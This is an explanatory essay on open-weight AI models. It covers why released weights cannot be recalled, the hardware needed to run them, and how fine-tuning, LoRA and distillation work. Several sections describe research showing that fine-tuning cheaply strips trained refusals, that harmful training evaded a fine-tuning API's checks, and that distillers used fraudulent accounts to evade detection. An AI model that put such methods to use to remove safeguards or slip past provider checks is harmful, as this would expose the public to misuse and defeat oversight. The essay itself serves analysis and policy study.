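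In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of its Cobalt Strike software it observed in use had fallen by 80% over two years. Fortra had an interest in showing success, and some of the decline may have come from criminals switching to other tools, such as the free program Sliver. Even if the true reduction was smaller, it was much more than anyone has achieved with a leaked model.

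The campaign made the cracked files less useful but didn't delete them, and people can presumably still find them. An attacker who uses Cobalt Strike needs a server that stays in contact with the victims' machines, and investigators can search the internet for such servers. By contrast, a person can use a downloaded language model to write a fraudulent email on a computer with no internet connection, then copy the email into an ordinary mail program. Investigators who find the email usually cannot tell which model wrote it, let alone where the model is.

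This still doesn't separate models from software in general, because a pirated image editor also works offline and leaves little trace. Cobalt Strike was unusually easy to pursue. It was also easy to tell which copies were illegitimate, because Fortra had licensed only some users, and copyright was part of the court case. OpenAI would have no such claim against someone who merely has a copy of gpt-oss-120b, because its licence lets everyone have one. Sliver's developers are in the same position because Sliver is open source.

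LLaMA, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Cobalt Strike are hard to withdraw for the same reason as any file that people want to keep. A takedown removes a public link, but someone who saved the file uploads it again, and the developer never learns how many copies exist. Model weights are no harder to recall than a program that people can run without contacting its developer.

Some software can be recalled after people have installed it. In March 2011, Google remotely deleted several dozen malicious apps from users' phones, which it could do because it controlled the app store and part of the phones' operating system. A model inside such an app could be deleted the same way, but a developer who publishes a file of weights has no such way to delete the copies people have downloaded.

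People seem to be able to produce altered copies of models more easily than of most software. A website can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by calculating a short digital fingerprint from its contents. A little further training, or storing the weights in fewer digits, changes the fingerprint but preserves most of the model's abilities. Programmers can disguise a program too, but this takes more understanding than retraining a model. A platform that wants to remove every version of a model therefore has to rely on names, descriptions and tests of how each version behaves, and uploaders can easily change the names and descriptions.

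### Controls that remain

After a release, most of the remaining controls belong to other companies. Hugging Face can remove a model from its search results and downloads, which at least deters casual users. Casper and colleagues accept that ending such services can make a model much less accessible.

Many users of large models pay a cloud company that has already installed the weights instead of downloading them. The company can stop offering a model or close a customer's account. It has less control over customers who rent computers and install a model themselves, since it often doesn't know what they are running. A cautious company can check who its customers are, but those it turns away may find a less careful company.

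Revoking a licence can help a developer withdraw a model, but only if the developer kept the right to revoke it, and then mainly with users who care about staying within the law. A developer that chooses a permissive licence, like the one for gpt-oss-120b, gives up this control in advance, and a stricter licence for the next version would not apply to the old one.

Hardware can limit who uses a model without anyone's having to enforce a rule. Take a model with about 3 trillion weights, also called parameters, each stored in 4 bits. A byte is 8 bits, so the weights alone need:

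3 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 1.5 trillion bytes, or 1.5 terabytes

Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Nineteen of them would be just enough to hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the owner would need three servers, or 24 processors. At about $25,000 each, roughly the price implied by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, the processors would cost $600,000, which is more than most individual criminals would spend on equipment.

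However, they can rent the hardware instead of buying it. If a cloud company charged $3 an hour for each processor, 24 would cost $72 an hour, which is affordable for an afternoon's use. Newer processors also have more memory. Eight Nvidia B300s have about 2.3 terabytes in total, enough to run the same model on one server.

Compression reduces the requirement further. With 2 bits per weight instead of 4, the example model would take up 750 gigabytes, though its answers would probably become less accurate. Many large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each word they produce. OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion. The owner of such a model can keep most of the weights in cheaper, slower memory and wait longer for the answers.

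This control barely applies to smaller models. At 4 bits per weight, gpt-oss-120b needs about 59 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. The smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a good home computer, and OpenAI notes that people can fine-tune it on consumer hardware. Hardware requirements may therefore still keep some criminals from using the most capable models for cyberattacks, but they don't prevent the sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only about a billion weights and can run on an ordinary gaming computer.

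## How fine-tuning changes what a released model does

An ordinary gaming computer that can run Stable Diffusion 1.5 can also fine-tune it, because fine-tuning starts from the finished weights instead of repeating pre-training. A clinic can use the same method to make a language model write better letters to patients, and a fraudster can use it to stop a model from refusing requests.

### Training on examples

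Suppose a clinic wants a chat model to write letters that patients can easily understand. Its staff collect a few hundred requests and pair each with a letter a doctor has approved. The training program gives the model a request and the beginning of the matching letter, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

Say the doctor's next word was "tablet" and the model gave it a probability of 10%. The program measures the error as the negative logarithm of that probability:

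error = −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30

If the model had given "tablet" 20%, the error would have been 1.61, and at 100% it would have been zero. The program then works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. This is the slope for that weight, and the program uses it to move the weight a tiny distance in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

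With a step size of 0.00001 and a slope of 2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.49998. One change that small hardly matters, but the program changes billions of weights at once and repeats the process for each batch of examples.

When a clinic fine-tunes a model on its letters, nobody chooses which weights should produce the clinic's style. The model also picks up whatever else the examples have in common. If all the letters are short, for instance, it may start giving short answers to unrelated questions.

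### LoRA

Training every weight takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store the slopes and some running averages as well as the weights themselves. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which most people know by the paper's short title. A model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

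W′ = W + BA

Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million entries. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the program trains:

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

In low-rank adaptation, a rank-8 update to the weight matrix W trains only 0.39% as many values as W contains. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the same dimensions for W and the update in its example.

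The product BA is as large as W, so the update can change every entry, but only in fairly simple patterns. Multiplying one column of 4,096 numbers by one row of 4,096 numbers fills a table, much as in a school multiplication table, and a rank-8 update is the sum of eight such tables. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only such simple changes. In their tests on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA did at least as well as training all the weights, and a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. The tasks included summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. GPT-3 could probably do much of this already, so the tests don't show that such a small update could teach a model a difficult new subject.

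For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who has the original model can add this file to it and subtract it later. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes.

People therefore share LoRA files much as computer game players share mods. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing number of ready-made LoRA files on Civitai and Hugging Face. Someone who has never trained a model can download one and use it.

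A developer could distribute a repair to an open model in the same form, so models are hard to patch for reasons other than file size.

### What the training costs

A common rule of thumb for the computation that training requires is:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction. Working out the slopes takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations in all. Consider a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training text:

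6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels, takes far less:

6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The pre-training takes 1.5 million times as much computation as the fine-tuning. A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second could finish the fine-tuning in 20 minutes but would need 57 years for the pre-training. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the fine-tuning would cost $1 and the pre-training $1.5 million.

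Fine-tuning costs more than this in practice, since people usually need several attempts and somebody has to collect and check the examples. For the clinic, the doctors' time would probably cost more than the computer's. LoRA doesn't reduce the computation much. Hu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 25% on GPT-3, so its main benefit is that people can train a model on smaller machines.

Removing safeguards is cheap even for fairly large models. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, researchers spent less than $200 using LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

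### Changing a program

Copying a program is easy too. Anyone may copy the source code of an open-source project and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. Some useful changes are also small, such as removing the licence check from Cobalt Strike. But a fork does what the original did until somebody changes its code. If the clinic wants its open-source appointment program to write letters in Welsh, a programmer has to design, write and test the new function. To get the same from a language model that knows some Welsh, the clinic needs good examples of Welsh letters, which its staff can judge without knowing how to program.

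This difference is shrinking because language models can now write much of the code. A doctor can describe the new function in a few sentences and get a working version. But the new code shouldn't change the clinic's appointment calendar, whereas training a model on Welsh letters might also change how it answers questions about medicines.

### Useful adaptations

Developers cannot prepare a model equally well for everyone. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages. At its highest reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b answered 85.9% of the questions correctly in Spanish but only 62.4% in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers. A Nigerian university that wants a model with better Yoruba can fine-tune the published weights without waiting for OpenAI. How much that would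 help depends partly on how much Yoruba was in the model's pre-training data.

Medicine is another promising use. On HealthBench, a test based on realistic conversations about health, gpt-oss-120b scored 57.6%, nearly as high as OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where money is short and patients' records are sensitive. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored only 42.5%, but it needs just 16 gigabytes of memory, so a clinic could adapt and run it on its own computer. OpenAI warns that neither model replaces a doctor.

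Fine-tuning can strengthen safeguards as well as weaken them. OpenAI points out that a company using gpt-oss can train it to resist the jailbreaks the company encounters. Casper and colleagues say access to weights also helps outside researchers, who have used DeepSeek's R1 to study the safety of a model close to the most advanced ones.

R1 is also a model whose refusals many people were glad to see removed. It avoided questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, or answered them with the official position. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer such questions. DeepSeek had not intended this change, but most people outside China would presumably call it an improvement. Technically, Perplexity did much the same as people who train a model to stop refusing requests for malicious code. A method that reliably prevented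 anyone from removing refusals would also have kept R1's censorship in place.

### Harmful adaptations

The best-documented harm involves image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it taken down, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that they found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

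Videos increased much faster than images, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most extreme legal category. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), some offenders fine-tune models on photographs of real abuse, which harms the children in those photographs again.

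These totals don't separate the output of fine-tuned and unmodified models, so they cannot show how much of the rise is due to fine-tuning. But the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), which summarises the IWF's research, lists fine-tuning among the advances behind the rise, because fine-tuning lets people produce made-to-order images.

Most of the evidence on text models is about what people have published, and there is less about how people have used it. Besides the thousands of models without safeguards on sites such as Hugging Face, Casper and colleagues mention some that people have fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. A model's existence doesn't show that anyone has used it in a crime, but such use would be hard to detect on a private computer.

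### Why trained refusals are fragile

After pre-training, developers train a model to refuse certain requests, using far fewer examples than in pre-training. This changes how the model responds to a request for malicious code, but leaves most of what it learned about it intact. In this respect, a refusal is like the licence check in a commercial program, which someone can remove without breaking any of the program's functions.

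*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed how little fine-tuning it took to remove refusals from the models of that time. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 1.8% to 88.8%.

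Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on an ordinary public collection of instructions and answers that wasn't designed to cause harm. The share of answers with the worst rating still rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Adding examples of good refusals to the training data lowered the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo only to around 20%. They worried that, for example, a company might fine-tune a model as a study aid for teenagers and assume that the original safeguards still work.

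More recent research has confirmed the effect on newer models and tried to explain it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless examples, either by changing all the weights or by using LoRA. They then used another model to classify the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. The table below gives the results and each model's score on a general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%.

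| Model and training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama, 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Llama, 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| Llama, 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, before | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% |
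| Qwen, 100 examples, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Qwen, 5,000 examples, all weights | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% |

In Qwen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most refusals while doing much less damage to general abilities, which is the result Guo and colleagues emphasise. Llama, however, lost nearly 14 points on the knowledge test, and after 5,000 examples it was barely better than guessing. A company that tested such a model before using it would probably reject it. LoRA, which many people already use, did far less damage to both models. But a version of Llama to which Guo and colleagues had given extra safety training still went from 0% to 24.5% unsafe answers after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples.

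Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without examples that push its weights in the opposite direction from its safety training, though such examples make the damage worse. Earlier researchers had suggested that a few of these unusual examples cause the harm. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 examples that pushed against the safety training least. This still made more than half of its answers unsafe, compared with about three-quarters for examples chosen at random.

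Their own explanation is that the model still recognises a harmful request after fine-tuning but no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. They support this partly with Fisher information, which measures how much small changes in the weights affect a model's answers. In the original model, this sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals, with the most sensitive direction of change accounting for 49% of it, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

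They also measured which words the model favored at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, words that begin a refusal still became more likely in the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer overtook them. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored almost all of the preference for refusing. That test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer comes just before the answer and copying its output would probably restore that preference wherever the damage had started.

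The most convincing evidence is how easily the refusals came back. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, then brought unsafe answers down to 0% by training them on ten examples of refusals. In the version of Llama with the most safety training, they also cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without any more training, by making the model begin every answer with an apology. This fits one of the explanations in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

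So a clinic that discovers the problem can repair its own copy cheaply, though a fraudster has no reason to.

Guo and colleagues tested only fairly small models, mostly in English. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 14 billion weights lost its refusals in the same way when researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, even though they used LoRA. Size alone evidently gives little protection against deliberate attempts to remove refusals. The effect of harmless fine-tuning on the largest models' refusals is less clear.

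How researchers measure safety also affects how much harm fine-tuning appears to do. A model can answer a harmful request without saying anything harmful, for instance by giving general advice. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers, so counting lost refusals tends to overstate the danger.

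Hosted models have the same problem if the provider offers fine-tuning. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) got harmful training past OpenAI's checks by using data that looked harmless.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b before the company released it. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of what people can do with a model after retraining it.

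The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, access to specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. The original training run took 2.1 million processor-hours, according to OpenAI's model card. At $3 an hour, that would cost $6.3 million, so this attacker would be held back more by a lack of expertise than of money.

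The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. It almost entirely stopped refusing and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking, using puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI didn't publish either version.

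The comparison models were OpenAI's hosted model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

#### Biology

Retraining greatly improved the model's scores on some biology tests. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about zero because it always refused to answer. The retrained model beat the human experts' score of about 20%. But it remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this task.

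The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on all the others. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests at least one other came close. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the retrained model scored about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

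#### Hacking

On professional-level puzzles, the hacking version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three points below o3. The researchers also asked the models to break into simulated computer networks, and none succeeded without hints.

The released model never refused the hacking tests. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early on approaches that might have worked. Training it on more puzzles didn't fix these general weaknesses. The researchers also tried several other ways to improve its results, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could afford that many attempts when searching for flaws in a copy of a program run on its own computers,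 but that many on a live system would probably alert the defenders.

#### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

The biology and hacking results show how removing a refusal differs from adding an ability. The released model could already answer many of the biology questions, and most of its improvement in biology came from training it to stop refusing them and from the web browser. In hacking, the model had no refusals to remove, and a well-equipped team using OpenAI's own training methods could add very little skill.

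Fine-tuning can teach an image generator to draw a particular person's face, which it didn't know before, with little computation. The abilities that people can add with so little computation seem to be narrow ones that build on what the model can already do. An image generator that can already draw faces needs to learn only a little more to draw a specific one, but a model that is bad at long tasks would have to improve at almost everything that hacking involves to learn to hack.

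A developer therefore learns little about the risk of publishing a model's weights by testing how often the model refuses requests. A better test would measure what the model can do once the refusals are removed, and what capabilities a determined group could add.

#### How far the results go

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it also showed the method to outside reviewers, who made 22 recommendations. It acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

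The study may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools basic. They also didn't try to continue pre-training on the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the work an attacker would do, so their scores can't show for certain whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

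The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the others, which an attacker could also have improved. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models already posed.

But that conclusion depends on which other models are available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels even if each were only slightly more capable than the last. They also expected that small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace. Their hacking results are already out of date as a guide to open models in general, because Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model that attackers can also fine-tune, wrote working exploit code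 in Anthropic's tests.

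## How distillation copies abilities without the weights

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so a developer can prevent most of it by keeping the weights on its own computers. But outsiders can still question a hosted model and train their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student.

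Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distil their large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. But a competitor can use the same method to copy abilities that another company spent far more to develop, and can then publish the student's weights even though the teacher's stay secret.

### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked at Google and wanted to move the abilities of a large, slow model into a small one that could serve many users. They argued that it is more useful to think of a model's knowledge as the way it turns inputs into outputs than to identify it with the weights, as people tend to do. If so, someone who collects enough inputs and outputs can copy the knowledge without seeing the weights.

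A teacher model's output can include probabilities for wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that labels photographs might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other.

The teacher gives every possible label a score, z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

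probability of label i = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ ÷ T) over all labels j)

T is the "temperature", which is normally 1. Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits looks at a rather curly 2 and has only three labels to choose from:

| Label | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

At the normal temperature, the label "7" gets so little probability that it hardly affects the student's training. Raising the temperature to 2 leaves the labels in the same order but makes the small probabilities large enough to learn from. The student then trains to reduce this error:

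error = T² × (−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ) + w × (−ln q of the correct label)

The sum compares the student's probabilities, q, with the teacher's, p, both at the raised temperature. The term after w is the ordinary error for the correct label at temperature 1, as in fine-tuning. Hinton and colleagues got the best results when w was small. They multiplied the sum by T² because a higher temperature shrinks its slopes by about that factor.

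For the teacher in the table, a student that gave each label a probability of one-third at T = 2 would have a sum of 1.10. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have the lowest possible sum, 0.83. This minimum is above zero because the teacher's probabilities are spread over three labels.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on a standard set of handwritten digits. Their large network misclassified 67 of the test images, and a smaller network trained the ordinary way misclassified 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it misclassified only 74.

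They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of these errors came from a single number in the student that made it answer "3" too rarely. After the researchers corrected that number, the student misread only 14 threes, although it had never trained on one. They chose the correction using the test results, so this result slightly overstates the student's ability. But the student had evidently learned a good deal about threes from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

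### Learning from text

Providers of hosted chatbots usually return only text, without the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. If the teacher gives "tablet" a 60% chance of being the next word and "pill" 30%, a student with access to the probabilities learns both figures from one question. An outsider sees only the word the teacher produced, and so has to fine-tune the student on pairs of questions and answers.

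Outsiders can make up for some of this loss by collecting more answers and asking for longer ones. A worked solution with 3,000 tokens gives the student 3,000 predictions to learn from and shows the intermediate steps as well as the result. A distiller can also have the teacher write exercises or mark the student's attempts, so that the student can train by reinforcement learning.

### From style to reasoning

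Early attempts with text seemed more successful than they were. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

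Tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving showed no such improvement. On factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight LLaMA scored 20 before the training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The student had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. It used lists where ChatGPT did and almost always sounded authoritative, and the raters often missed its mistakes.

But when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had written, its score rose to 27, so narrow imitation worked fairly well even then. They also found that starting from a better base model helped far more than training on more conversations, and concluded that a student model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training.

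DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it distilled its open-weight reasoning model R1 into smaller models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 others. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the two largest students beat OpenAI's hosted model o1-mini at mathematics and coding. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems, while o1-mini solved 63.6%.

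DeepSeek also trained a model of that size for the same skill without a teacher, using large-scale reinforcement learning, but the model reached only 47.0%. A model of this size learned much more from R1's solutions than from trial and error.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. DeepSeek's students started from stronger base models than LLaMA and trained on long solutions in fields where a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek could discard the incorrect solutions. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, R1, and could see all of its reasoning.

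The method is cheap for anyone who already has a good base model. Assume that each of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had 5,000 tokens and that a provider charged $25 per million tokens for answers like them:

800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000

By the rule of thumb for training costs, fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight student once on all of this takes:

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion = 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations

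A processor that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 530 hours for the training, and a cloud company might charge $1,600 for that time. The answers would cost about sixty times as much, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of developing a leading model from scratch.

The newest measurements appear in Xu's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic trained a student on the full reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8, and the student scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in software projects. When the training used only summaries of the reasoning, the student scored 71.8%. Using the full reasoning instead of summaries therefore raised the score by nearly nine points, but the total gain from distillation can't be calculated without the untrained student's score.

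### Anthropic's accusations of February 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude anyway to train their own models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, which focused on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot AI was responsible for over 3.4 million. Moonshot targeted the same skills, along with data analysis, image understanding and building agents that operate a computer. It later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

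DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at just over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a set of criteria, and suggest harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents. Anthropic thinks the replacements helped DeepSeek train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects the Chinese government censors.

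The companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

A single request from such a campaign can look ordinary, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. To identify who ran them, it compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. Some of these details led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and others matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

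Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the requests with MiniMax's published plans. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier suspicion about its use of OpenAI's models in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It said it had trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not added such answers deliberately.

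Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it because the company did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since the accused companies are its competitors and it used the same statement to argue for American controls on AI chip exports. However, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation of their models that month. Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

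### The American government's response

On 23 April, the White House published a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation. ASIS International reported that the administration planned to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. Lawfare's commentators doubted that this would worry Chinese developers much.

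In July the US administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its new flagship model, Kimi K3. China denied the accusation (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of this open-weight model made a year of unresolved policy arguments urgent.

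The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In the same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February and gave figures for five of them. Because those figures cover periods of different lengths, the last column divides each total by the number of days in its period.

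| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

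DeepSeek's campaign had been the smallest in February, but the company now produced several times as many exchanges in a day as Anthropic had counted in that whole campaign. Not every exchange was a training example, however. Zhipu mostly used Claude to tidy up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for its engineering work.

Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies. Anthropic found that Moonshot had done this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and had saved at least some of the replies for training. Some of the customers' messages contained passwords and other confidential information, which reached an American company without the customers' knowledge. Some companies could get Claude's answers without querying it, because resellers recorded their users' conversations and sold them.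 SenseTime bought such transcripts, according to Anthropic.

### How much distillation explains

The American agencies make the strongest claim about the Chinese models, calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. They consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. Anthropic made a weaker claim in February, writing that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Kratsios's memo said that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also doubted whether their abilities would last.

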